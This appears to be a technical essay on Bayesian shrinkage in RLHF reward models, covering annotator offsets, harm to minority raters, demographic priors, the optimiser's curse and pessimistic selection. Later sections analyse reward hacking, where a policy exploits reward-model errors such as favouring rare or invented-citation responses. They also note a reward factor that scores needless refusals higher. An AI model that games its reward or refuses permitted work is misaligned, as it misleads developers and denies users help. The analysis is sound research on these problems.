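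In reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, the offset doesn't change the best policy because it adds the same amount to every response's reward. A slope of 2 has the same effect as halving the penalty. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, their reward gap is 1 and the penalty strength is 1. The best policy chooses the higher-reward response 73% of the time. Either a slope of 2 or half the penalty raises this to 88%.

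| Use of the score | Effect of the offset | Effect of a positive slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, best-of-n | none | none |
| Bradley–Terry probability | none | changes the confidence |
| GRPO | none | none |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty | none on the best policy | same as changing the penalty |
| Predicting a person's rating | shifts it | stretches it |

The table assumes that all the responses to a prompt go through one person's line. Slopes can matter more if a developer normalises rewards across prompts from many people, because people who stretch the scale then have more influence. They can also matter more if the developer adds up scores for several qualities, each with its own slope.

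Raj reports one experiment with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training against the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had drifted a certain distance, while training against the PEBS reward remained stable. A simple explanation, suggested by the algebra, is that the correction may have changed the overall scale of the reward, and with it the effective strength of the penalty. Giving the uncorrected reward the same scale, or tuning the penalty separately for each reward, would test this.

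Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss implies a reward, but the derivation in *RewardUQ* shows that any part of that reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Standard DPO uses the label for which response won, not a PEBS score, so Raj relabelled the preference pairs using the corrected reward and trained new models on them. Accuracy on pairs from new people rose by 8.8 percentage points with one base model and by an average of 12.9 over seven runs with another.

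These gains are large, but they probably aren't due to shrinkage. If relabelling means choosing the response with the higher corrected score, the corrected and uncorrected rewards give the same labels, because a positive slope and an offset don't change which score is higher. The improvement could instead come from replacing noisy human choices with a reward model's more consistent ones. The paper needs a control model trained on pairs relabelled with the uncorrected reward.

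Annotators' offsets matter when different people rate the responses being compared. Suppose an annotator who rates 15 points below average gives A a 60, and one who rates 10 points above average gives B a 70. Subtracting these offsets changes the scores to 75 for A and 60 for B, which reverses the ranking. The benefit is smaller than this example suggests because single ratings are very noisy. With the PRISM variances and six earlier ratings from each annotator, subtracting the shrunken offsets would reduce the variance of the comparison by about 10%. Having one person rate both responses would reduce it by 17% and would not require estimating offsets.

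## Effects on annotators with uncommon views

Shrinkage lowers the average error by moving every estimate toward the middle, but it can make estimates less accurate for people whose true values lie far from the middle. In preference data, these people include annotators with uncommon tastes.

### How many people lose, and how much

Shrinkage raises the expected error for people who are far enough from the mean. With the PRISM rating offsets and six ratings, this happens beyond 18 points from the mean, or 1.7 standard deviations of the true offsets. The table shows how this limit changes with the number of ratings and gives the expected squared errors for a person 30 points from the mean.

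| Ratings | Distance at which shrinkage starts to hurt | People beyond it | Error at 30 points, own average | Error at 30 points, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5 | 4% | 276 | 471 |
| 6 | 18.0 | 9% | 92 | 205 |
| 20 | 16.1 | 13% | 28 | 51 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 15% | 11 | 16 |

As people give more ratings, shrinkage hurts a larger share of them but hurts each one less. That share never exceeds 16% if the offsets are normally distributed.

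Estimates for equally unusual people also differ depending on how many ratings each person gave. If two people both rate 20 points below average, the expected estimate is −11 for the one with six ratings and −18 for the one with 50. Raj points out that if people from underrepresented populations tend to give fewer ratings, their estimates would lose more of their individuality.

The same trade-off applies to tastes, which, unlike offsets, also affect choices between two responses.

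### One prior for two groups

Suppose that for some kind of response pair, 90% of people have a reward gap of +1 in favour of response A and 10% have a gap of −3, so they strongly prefer B. The mean gap is 0.6 and the variance across people is 1.44. If each label is a reading of the person's gap with a noise variance of 14.4, one label has a weight of 0.09 and ten labels together have a weight of 0.5.

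If we fit a single normal prior to everyone, a minority member with ten labels has an expected estimate of 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 0.6, or −1.2. With two labels, the expected estimate is zero. With one label, it is +0.27, so the model predicts that this person will prefer the response they strongly dislike.

Choices work in much the same way. In the earlier example, the annotator liked short answers, but the prior on their liking for length was $N(1,1)$. After the annotator chooses the shorter response once, the most probable value for that liking is still +0.40, and after the second such choice it is zero. The model predicts a preference for short answers only after the third choice.

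A better prior can help. With a two-component prior that puts 90% of its probability at +1 and 10% at −3, we can use Bayes' rule to infer which group each person probably belongs to. If we already know everyone's group, we can instead shrink each person's estimate toward their group's mean. The table compares these priors, each set to the correct population values.

| | Minority estimate, 1 label | Minority estimate, 10 labels | Minority error, 10 labels | Majority error, 10 labels | Average error, 10 labels |
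|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own average | −3.00 | −3.00 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| One normal prior | +0.27 | −1.20 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Two-component prior | +0.18 | −2.25 | 1.86 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Known groups | −3.00 | −3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The normal prior halves the average error compared with using people's own averages, but it makes the minority's error two and a half times as large. The two-component prior removes most of this harm once people have given ten labels. It does little for people with one label, because one label isn't enough to identify someone's group and nine people in ten belong to the majority. Even with ten labels, using minority members' own averages would give a slightly lower squared error for them, because the model sometimes misclassifies them as majority members. The errors are zero with known groups only because everyone in a group is identical in this example.

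A developer would also have to learn from the data that there are two groups. With one label per person, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.8 and the groups are 4 apart, so a histogram of the labels would show a single hump.

A prior with two clusters can also give poor estimates for people who belong to neither. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, study a prior with half its probability at −2 and half at +2, for data with a noise variance of 1. Every estimate then lies between −2 and +2, so a person whose true value is 10 gets an estimate at least 8 too low. They replace 20% of the prior with a distribution chosen to make the estimation problem as hard as possible. This limits the expected squared error to about 1.67 times that of the raw observation, whatever the true value is.

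Minorities can also have too little influence on the common mean. PEBS, Raj's method for correcting individual rating scales, weights each person's slope by its precision when it calculates the common slope, so people with many ratings count for more. If we did this in the two-group example, where majority members had given ten labels each and minority members one, the common mean would rise from 0.6 to 0.96, almost the majority's own value.

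### Limiting the movement and restoring the spread

Statisticians have two classical remedies that don't require anyone to identify the minority. The limited-translation rule of Efron and Morris, which Koenker and Gu write out, shrinks an estimate as usual until it has moved by a fixed maximum $c$, and then stops:

$$\text{movement toward the mean} = \min\big((1-\omega)\,|y-\mu|,\ c\big)$$

The table applies the rule to PRISM offsets from six ratings, whose standard error is 9.6 points.

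| Maximum movement | Average error | Error at 30 points from the mean | Limit on anyone's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 51 | 205 | none |
| 9.6 points | 53 | 162 | 184 |
| 4.8 points | 62 | 113 | 115 |
| 0 (own average) | 92 | 92 | 92 |

Limiting shrinkage to moving a person's estimate at most one standard error from their own average keeps about 95% of the average benefit and guarantees that nobody's expected error is more than twice that of their own average. A limit of half a standard error keeps about three quarters of the benefit and protects people with unusual offsets much more.

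A prior with heavier tails than the normal distribution has a similar effect, because it gives extreme true values more probability. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) shows that a double-exponential prior, which has heavier tails than the normal, produces almost the same estimates as limited translation. With a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails, the estimate shrinks less towards the mean as the observation gets further from it. On the data for 18 baseball players that Efron and Morris used, Cauchy priors lowered the prediction error by up to 7%.

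Pericchi and Pérez call this "the Clemente problem" after Roberto Clemente, the best early-season hitter in those data. Shrinkage cut his early average of 0.400 to a prediction of 0.290, and he finished at 0.346. The raw average was off by 0.054 and the shrunk prediction by 0.056, so the two were about equally accurate that season. The simulated seasons described earlier are better evidence that shrinkage hurts players like him.

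Both remedies help less when labels are very sparse. A single PRISM rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points, so a rating 30 points below expectation is more likely to come from an ordinary person than from a very severe one. A rule that doesn't shrink it mostly preserves noise. Heavy tails can also cause problems when annotators choose between responses. If an annotator always picks the longer response, the labels are consistent with both a large preference for length and an enormous one. Only the prior can then rule out enormous values, and the Cauchy prior gives them so much probability that the posterior mean is infinite. We would have to use the most probable value instead, or a prior with lighter tails.

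The other remedy, constrained Bayes, corrects the spread of the shrunk estimates, whose variance is $\omega\tau^2$ instead of $\tau^2$. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) credits Louis (1984) with deriving the best estimates whose mean and variance match those of the true values. If everyone has the same number of labels, this means weighting a person's own average by $\sqrt{\omega}$ instead of $\omega$.

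With six PRISM ratings, the constraint raises the weight on a person's own average from 0.56 to 0.75. The average squared error rises from 51 to 59, but for a person 30 points from the mean it falls from 205 to 109. The constraint helps most with counting unusual people. About 6.3% of true offsets lie more than 20 points from the mean, compared with 16.5% of raw averages and 1.3% of shrunk estimates. The constrained estimates give the correct 6.3%, but only about 40% of the people they put beyond 20 points are truly that far from the mean. They are therefore suitable for measuring how common an unusual habit is, but much less so for identifying who has it.

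### Whom PEBS made worse off

PEBS lowered the prediction error for 71.9% of the 1,394 PRISM participants and raised it for 28.1%, compared with using a single line for everyone. People with unusual offsets should gain most from replacing that line with a personal one, which casts doubt on Raj's view that these figures show the trade-off minority raters face.

The people who lose in this comparison are probably typical raters. The common line already suits them, and the noise in their own ratings moves their estimates away from it. If we consider only the offsets, PEBS has a larger expected error than the common value when

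$$d^2 < \frac{\omega V}{2-\omega}$$

where $V$ is the sampling variance of the person's own average. With six ratings, this is true of people within 6 points of the mean, or 42% of the population. With 50 ratings, it is true of people within 3 points, or 22%. PRISM participants averaged almost 50 ratings, so typical people could account for most of the 28.1%.

To see whether shrinkage hurts dissenters, we need to compare PEBS with a line fitted separately for each person. PEBS did better for 77.3% of participants and did not for the other 22.7%. Considering offsets alone, we would expect shrinkage not to help about 15% of people with 50 ratings, and chance in each person's few held-out ratings could explain much of the difference.

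Neither comparison shows how far from the mean the losers were, because Raj plots the gains against the number of ratings. He recommends auditing minority raters when decisions depend on people at the extremes. A developer could split each person's ratings into three parts, one to see how unusual the person is, one to fit the methods and one to measure the methods' errors. Using the same ratings to find the unusual people and to judge the methods would favour the raw averages, because noise in those ratings would make some typical people look unusual.

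### Disagreement, scarcity and prediction error

Other methods also have larger errors for people who disagree with the rest. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used 46 English-language datasets to test 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings of texts. The algorithms ranged from simple averages and matrix factorisation to neural networks with a separate part for each annotator. The researchers measured each person's disagreement as the average share of other annotators who gave the same text a different rating, and scarcity as the share of texts the person hadn't rated.

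Lowmanstone and colleagues then compared people within the same dataset and algorithm. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement went with an increase of 0.025 in squared error, measured as a fraction of the squared rating range. On a 100-point scale, this would be 250 squared points, almost half of PEBS's squared error on PRISM. An additional standard deviation of scarcity went with an increase of only 0.001, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The result for disagreement held when they left out any one family of algorithms.

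They conclude that these algorithms tend to be biased toward people with popular opinions. This is plausible, but the disagreement score can't separate unusual opinions from careless answers. Someone who clicks at random also disagrees with others often, and no algorithm can predict that person well. Asking annotators the same questions again would show how much of the additional error comes from stable views.

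The result for scarcity is weaker evidence than it seems. The difference between 5 and 50 labels is the same by this measure as that between 505 and 550, but shrinkage theory predicts a much larger effect in the first case. The analysis also gives more weight to people with more held-out ratings, so people with very few labels barely affect it. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold data are unlikely to get much worse predictions, though they note that their evidence is only correlational. The result provides little guidance for someone deciding whether to give five labels or none.

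### Shrinking toward demographic groups

Shrinking toward group averages can lower the average error, but when the groups are demographic, it can also attribute the wrong view to someone because of their category. To see who gains and who loses, suppose that a demographic category covers a fifth of the population in the two-group example, and that 40% of people in the category and 2.5% of everyone else hold the minority view. The mean gap is then −0.6 inside the category and 0.9 outside it. The table shows expected estimates after one label.

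| | True gap | Shrunk toward the common mean | Shrunk toward category means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority view, in the category | −3 | +0.27 | −0.77 |
| Majority view, in the category | +1 | +0.64 | −0.49 |
| Minority view, outside the category | −3 | +0.27 | +0.63 |
| Majority view, outside the category | +1 | +0.64 | +0.91 |

The average squared error falls from 1.31 to 1.00, and the model predicts the right sign for minority members inside the category. But most people in the category hold the majority view, and the model now predicts that they hold the minority view. Estimates for minority members outside the category also get worse.

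In this example, the category explains a quarter of the variance between people, whereas gender, the only characteristic Raj could link to PRISM offsets, explained less than 2%.

Demographic differences are clearer in judgments of safety. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) analysed 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one conversation, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. 70% of Black raters called this reply unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The study's model has a term for each rater and each conversation, along with effects for race, gender, age, education and combinations of race with the others. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

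Adding the combinations barely improved predictions, lowering the total log-loss from 47,374 to 47,349. A model without demographic information had a loss of 56,412, but it probably covered more ratings, because 44 of the roughly 250 raters hadn't reported their race. When Homan and colleagues added demographics, the share of variance that the whole model explained rose only from 59% to 60%. This is unsurprising, because with about 400 ratings per person, the rater terms can already capture most of what demographics would add. The study is therefore a better guide to how groups differ than to how much a demographic prior would help with someone who has given five labels.

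Some groups have too little data for precise estimates. Among people with at most a high-school education, Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters were 3.1 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 15.7. The dataset has only ten Indigenous raters. The model partially pools raters and conversations, but it gives each demographic effect a separate weak prior instead of estimating how much groups vary. Pooling the groups too would narrow the interval, but it would also move a small group's estimate toward the others, so a group with truly unusual views would face the same trade-off as an unusual individual.

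Some dissenting raters may be missing from the data. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers excluded 31 raters as unreliable. The grounds for suspicion included unusually frequent disagreement, repetitive answers and odd completion times. The researchers inspected the response patterns before excluding anyone, which lowers the risk of treating dissent as error but doesn't remove it.

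Demographics can help predict the judgments of groups even when they help little with individuals. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether particular annotators would find a text offensive, with and without a demographic profile. The table shows results for models that they prompted but didn't train further. The profiles came with instructions to reason about how the text might affect a person with that profile.

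| | Without profiles | With profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy for individuals | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Squared error for a group's share | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| Squared error for the population's share | 0.191 | 0.128 |

With further training, profiles lowered the accuracy of predictions for individuals from 58.3% to 56.5% but still improved predictions for groups and the population. Wang and colleagues explain that personal quirks cancel out in an average, while differences between groups remain.

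Part of the gain may come simply from profiles making a model's answers vary. If a model without profiles gives the same yes or no for every annotator of a text, its predicted share can only be 0% or 100%. When the true share is 40%, a prediction of 0% has a squared error of 0.16. Varied answers can average closer to 40% even if the model has no information about the groups. Variation can't explain the whole gain, because profiles also improved the models' direct estimates of how a broad population would judge each text.

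Across the three datasets, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels on the same text. Most of this variation may be noise, so 6.2% of it could be a much larger share of the variance between people. With the PRISM variances, 6.2% of the variance of single ratings would be over a third of the variance between people. A characteristic that strong would reduce the expected squared error with six ratings by about 20%, if it shifted a person's ratings equally on every text. In two of the datasets, the strongest characteristic explained only 1.7% and 2.6% of the variation.

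People within a demographic group disagree a great deal. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five responses each. Agreement about toxicity within groups defined by gender, ethnicity or politics was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models trained on liberals' ratings nevertheless differed from models trained on conservatives' ratings by 5 percentage points in how much they improved on emotional awareness. A group average can therefore affect a model's behaviour even when it describes many members of the group badly.

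A prior can also be based on information other than demographics. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found that asking annotators about their online experiences reduces the need for demographic information when predicting their ratings of offensive text. Annotators' answers may also be closer than demographics to the views that the model has to predict.

### Good estimates can be averaged away

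Suppose we knew everyone's gap exactly in the two-group example. We would still have to decide which response a single reward should favour.

| Rule | Response favoured |
|---|---|
| Highest average reward | A, by 0.6 |
| Majority vote | A, by 90% to 10% |
| Equal weight for each group | B, by 1.0 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off person | B |

We can't determine which rule is right by collecting more labels. Under the first rule, the minority has a tenth of the total weight and would need more than a quarter to change the result.

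If everyone has the same number of labels, shrinking every estimate toward the common mean leaves the average unchanged, so a reward based on the average is the same with or without shrinkage. Rules that protect people with strong objections are more sensitive to shrinkage. With one label per person, the minority's expected gap is +0.27, so a developer who gave each group equal weight would expect both groups to favour A.

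Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) show in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that averaging predictions can undo the benefit of modelling annotators individually. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three people. They trained one model on majority labels. Another had a separate output for each of 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and they averaged these outputs into one prediction. On posts where annotators disagreed, the majority-label model matched a minority label 29% of the time and the averaged model 31%.

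Muhumuza and colleagues note that averaging may erase minority predictions even if the separate outputs have learned them. If nine outputs give "hateful" a probability of 30% and the tenth gives it 95%, the average is only 36.5%. The paper doesn't report how well each output predicted its own annotator's labels, so poor individual estimates may also have contributed to the loss. Annotators with fewer than 50 posts had no output, whereas a hierarchical model could have included them.

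The averaged model was less confident when it was wrong about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, giving the wrong label an average probability of 50% instead of 71%. A developer could use that uncertainty to send contested posts to human reviewers, even though the averaged prediction still matches the majority view.

Keeping every label in the training data doesn't settle how much weight uncommon views get either. Ali and colleagues found that training on all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. But their 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 responses, so the majority-vote model had far fewer training labels. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the model reflects minority views better.

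Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the weights explicit. As Muhumuza and colleagues describe it, the system models every annotator and lets the developer choose each demographic group's weight in a prediction. With accurate estimates for the two-group example, a jury of twelve would on average favour A if it had one minority member and B if it had four. Accurate predictions of how jurors would vote don't justify the developer's choice of jury.

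Fleisig and colleagues use the text to choose which group's judgment to predict. Their model predicts individual annotators' ratings and which group a statement targets, then combines the two to predict how members of that group would rate it. They focus on the targeted group because it may be a small fraction of the annotators, so an average over everyone could miss its judgment. The model was 22% better than their baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much annotators would disagree. The rule makes sense for insults, where one group bears most of the harm. It doesn't apply to most of the comparisons used to train a reward model, such as a choice between a short explanation and a long one, because neither response targets anyone.

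## Estimation errors that an optimiser or a rater can exploit

An estimation error in a reward model is exploitable if it depends on something that the policy (the language model trained against the reward) or an annotator can choose. For example, if the reward model adds 5 points to every response with a bulleted list, the policy can raise its reward by writing lists. If the reward model instead scores every response to a prompt 5 points too high, the policy gains nothing, because it doesn't choose the prompt.

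### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error. Best-of-n selection picks the response with the largest error. On average, its score is too high by 1.77 standard deviations of the error, even though the scores are unbiased before selection.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The overestimate shrinks slowly as the options' true values move apart. With three equally good options and an error standard deviation of 1, it averages 0.85. If the true values are 1 apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the overestimate still averages 0.54. The 2006 paper printed 0.22 for that case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

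Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for options whose true values vary. In the notation used here, the top score among $N$ is too high by

$$m_N\sqrt{V(1-\omega)}$$

on average, where $V$ is the error variance, $\omega$ is the shrinkage weight and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The table takes true rewards and errors that both have variance 1, so $\omega$ is one half.

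| Responses | Average top score | Average true reward of that response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The true reward is always half the score, but it still rises as the search gets longer. Errors of this kind therefore make a developer too optimistic without making a longer search harmful. The true reward falls only if something else goes wrong, such as the model consistently overrating one kind of response.

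Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with its Bayesian posterior mean. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes their approach as a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. It works because the posterior mean $m_i$ is the expected true value $\theta_i$ given all the data. The data also determine which option $i^*$ we select, so knowing that we selected it adds no information:

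$$E[\theta_{i^*} \mid \text{data}] = m_{i^*}$$

On average, the selected option is therefore worth what we predict, no matter how many options we search. In the table, shrinking a top score of 2.50 by half gives 1.25, which is correct.

This guarantee holds only if the prior is right. If we overestimate the variance of the true rewards and use a weight of 0.7, we predict 1.75 for a response worth 1.25. The prior also has to describe the responses that the search can reach. If a developer estimates the prior from one model's responses and then trains that model for thousands of steps, the trained model's responses may come from a different population.

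When every score has the same error variance, shrinkage corrects how good we expect the top response to be, but doesn't change which response comes first. It can change which comes first when some scores are more precise than others.

### Unequal numbers of labels

Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is the true reward plus noise with variance 4. Response A belongs to a common type with 80 labels, so its estimate has a variance of 0.05. Response B belongs to a rare type with two labels, so its estimate has a variance of 2.

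| | Raw estimate | Variance | Weight | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

B has the higher raw estimate, but A has the higher expected reward after shrinkage. There is still a 38% chance that B is better.

Searching over many responses makes the difference much larger. If half of all responses have estimates as precise as A's and half as imprecise as B's, 96% of the raw scores above 3 belong to the imprecise half. After shrinkage, 99% of the estimates above 2 belong to the precise half. A policy trained on raw estimates would therefore move toward the kinds of response that developers know least about, while shrinkage favours those with plenty of labels. In the extreme case of a pair with a single label, the estimated gap has no upper limit without a prior.

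### Rare responses that look average

Shrinkage also pulls low estimates up. Suppose answers that invent a citation are rare and have a true reward of −1.5. Two labels give a raw estimate of −1.5, which shrinks to −0.5. Plain admissions of ignorance are well measured, so their raw estimate of −0.6 shrinks only to −0.57. The policy now gets a higher estimated reward for inventing the citation than for admitting ignorance.

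Across repeated samples of two labels, the raw estimate for the invented citation would beat the alternative 26% of the time, and the shrunken estimate would beat it 56% of the time. With no labels, the shrunken estimate is exactly average, so an untested kind of response beats every response that people have marked as below average. This is most likely on hard prompts, because all of the familiar answers to them may be poor.

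The best Bayesian guess is still −0.5 if the rare kind is a random draw from the population. But some kinds of response may be rare because they are bad. Earlier training may have taught the model to avoid them, so few reached annotators. Shrinking them toward the average of all kinds then repeats the mistake of pooling pitchers with other baseball players. If rare kinds have an average reward of −1, shrinking toward that average gives −1.17, and the policy chooses the honest answer. To estimate that average, the developer has to deliberately collect labels on some rare responses.

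### Accurate on average and wrong where it matters

A test on ordinary data may miss such errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study models that analysts use both to choose a decision and to predict its benefit. They construct two cases in which a model trained on randomly assigned decisions is accurate and stable when retrained, but its predicted benefit for the chosen decision is false.

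In the first case, the model has the wrong shape. The true outcome rises in a straight line to 1 as some quantity goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 as the quantity reaches 1. A straight line fitted through the origin has a typical error of only 0.06 over the whole range, but its highest prediction, 0.995, is at the far end, where the true outcome is 0. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" from responses of moderate length could fail in the same way.

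Their second case is more relevant here because the model has the right form and shrinkage causes the error. It concerns placing refugees in two cities, but we can restate it for responses. Let $x$ be the quality of a response's content, with a standard normal distribution, and suppose the true reward is $x$ in any format. Nearly all the labelled responses use one common format, so we can't tell from the data whether quality matters in general or only in that format. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, splits the weight equally between the two explanations.

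| Content quality | Predicted reward, common format | Predicted reward, rare format | True reward, either format |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Bad content looks half as bad in the rare format, so the policy the model scores highest puts good answers in the common format and bad ones in the rare format. The model predicts an average gain of 0.20 from this, but the true gain is zero. If 1% of the labelled responses use the rare format, the model's typical error on data with that mix is only 0.05. Retraining on new data of the same kind reproduces the mistake, so comparing models trained on separate data doesn't reveal it, but enough labels in the rare format would. The proof that the problem persists in large datasets uses a rare option that becomes rarer as the data grow.

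This result is consistent with Smith and Winkler. Ridge regression gives a posterior mean under a normal prior, so the predicted gains would be right on average if reality were a random draw from that prior. Under this prior, however, "quality matters everywhere" and "quality matters only in the common format" are equally plausible. A developer who believes that quality matters about equally in every format should give the format-specific weight a much smaller prior variance. With a tenth of the variance, the false gain falls from 0.20 to 0.04.

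Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement with 43 locations and 33,000 people in the training data. They arranged the outcomes so that no assignment could raise total employment. The models still predicted gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies of real placements. Evaluating the assignments with models retrained on resampled data still produced large false gains for two of the three types of model. The simulation shows that this way of evaluating placement algorithms would indicate success whether or not they worked, but it doesn't prove that the real ones fail.

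The best check is to measure outcomes under the new policy. This is hard with refugees but fairly easy with language models, because a developer can show people responses from the trained model and the old one. A sample of 400 independent comparisons gives a win rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. This estimate is unbiased only if the developer doesn't also use the comparisons to choose the model. If ten models are equally good and the developer picks the one with the best measured win rate, the winner's curse inflates that rate by about 4 points on average. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes searching instead for a policy whose improvement a later test can confirm. This gives up some expected benefit in exchange for stronger evidence that the new policy is better.

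### Choosing by a lower bound

Pessimistic selection subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate and picks the response with the highest result. The table uses the posterior mean minus one posterior standard deviation, with the same prior and variances as before.

| | Raw estimate | Shrunken estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common kind, good | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Rare kind, seems good | 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
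| Rare kind, seems excellent | 3.6 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| Common kind, poor | −0.6 | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| Rare kind, seems bad | −1.5 | −0.50 | −1.32 |

Pessimism corrects the error that shrinkage caused with the invented citation, because the rare bad response now scores well below the common poor one. But in the third row, selecting by the lower bound rules out the response that seems excellent, even though it has a 70% chance of being better than the common good one. A developer who always selects this way will see few unfamiliar responses and may never learn that some of them are better.

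The bound has to use the posterior standard deviation, which measures how far the truth may lie from the estimate, rather than how much the estimate would vary if we collected new labels. With two labels on the rare kind, the posterior standard deviation is 0.82, but the shrunken estimate would have a standard deviation of only 0.47 across repeated collections, because shrinkage holds it near the average. With no labels, the posterior standard deviation is 1 and the estimate does not vary at all. Retraining a shrunken model on resampled data and measuring how much its scores vary can therefore make the scores look very certain for responses that nobody has labelled.

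Ensembles of reward models have a similar weakness when their errors are correlated. By Arbuzov's formula, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent judges would. If twelve reward models learn the same error from the same labels, their scores will agree, and a penalty based on their disagreement will be small.

Liu, Lu and Sun tested a cautious version of best-of-n that uses the lower end of a confidence interval calculated from their model of annotator reliability. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and judged quality with a separate, larger reward model. They also added the lower bound to three existing methods that already had their own penalties. The cautious version won 17 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows the larger model's average scores for ordinary best-of-n and for a method that penalises answers far from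 what the language model usually writes.

| Candidates | Ordinary | Ordinary, cautious | Distance penalty | Distance penalty, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

Quality peaked at 40 candidates and then fell. This is overoptimisation, where optimising the reward model harder makes the true result worse. Using a pessimistic lower bound raised the scores by about 2% at most in the ordinary case and barely slowed the fall. From 40 to 128 candidates, ordinary best-of-n lost 50.5 points and the pessimistic version lost 50.1. Keeping answers close to typical ones helped far more, adding between 64 and 134 points without the lower bound. This fits Liu, Shi and Sun's explanation that the usual penalty on drift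 in reinforcement learning limits how far a policy can exploit flaws in the reward model. Such a penalty also holds back unusual improvements.

The gain may be small because the confidence intervals measure sampling noise, while the overrated answers come from a stable bias. The intervals assume that the reward is an exact weighted sum of the network's features, so they can't include errors from the features. Liu, Lu and Sun make the same assumption when they prove that the cautious rule approaches the best choice as labels accumulate.

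Another possible cause is that they calculate the bound separately for each answer, although only uncertainty about the gap between rewards affects the choice, as we saw with ensembles. If two rewards each have a standard error of 0.4 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the gap has a standard error of 0.18. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.57. Bounding the gap between each answer and a familiar reference answer would avoid this problem.

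### Rewards that can only add

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward to a weighted sum of about a thousand factors computed from each response, using a shared set of weights. The factors and weights are all zero or positive. Both have a prior that favours values near zero, which should leave only a few active and remove features that matter little. The network outputs a distribution for each factor instead of a single value.

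The method doesn't track how many labels a prompt or an annotator has, so it doesn't shrink estimates according to label count. The prior is also weak. Its term in the training loss has a coefficient of 0.00001, whereas a standard variational approximation to the posterior would use 1. The prior has some effect, because accuracy fell when Duan and colleagues made the coefficient larger or smaller. But the non-negative form and the random sampling during training may account for much of the benefit.

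With this form, a response that activates no factors gets a reward of zero, the lowest possible, instead of the average. This usefully resembles pessimism about unfamiliar responses if they leave the factors inactive, but nothing guarantees that they do. The drawback is that the model can't subtract points for a fault. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe some of the factors, and one fires on poor safety behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its weight is 0.0302, slightly above the 0.0289 for clear step-by-step instructions. By itself, that factor raises the score of a needless refusal, so the model needs other factors to rank the refusal below a good answer.

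In best-of-n tests with up to 405 candidates, the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gave its chosen responses the highest scores, but a separate reward model used as the standard rated them lowest and rated the non-negative model's choices higher. On a test set whose bad responses are deliberately longer and better formatted, accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, still worse than guessing, although the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

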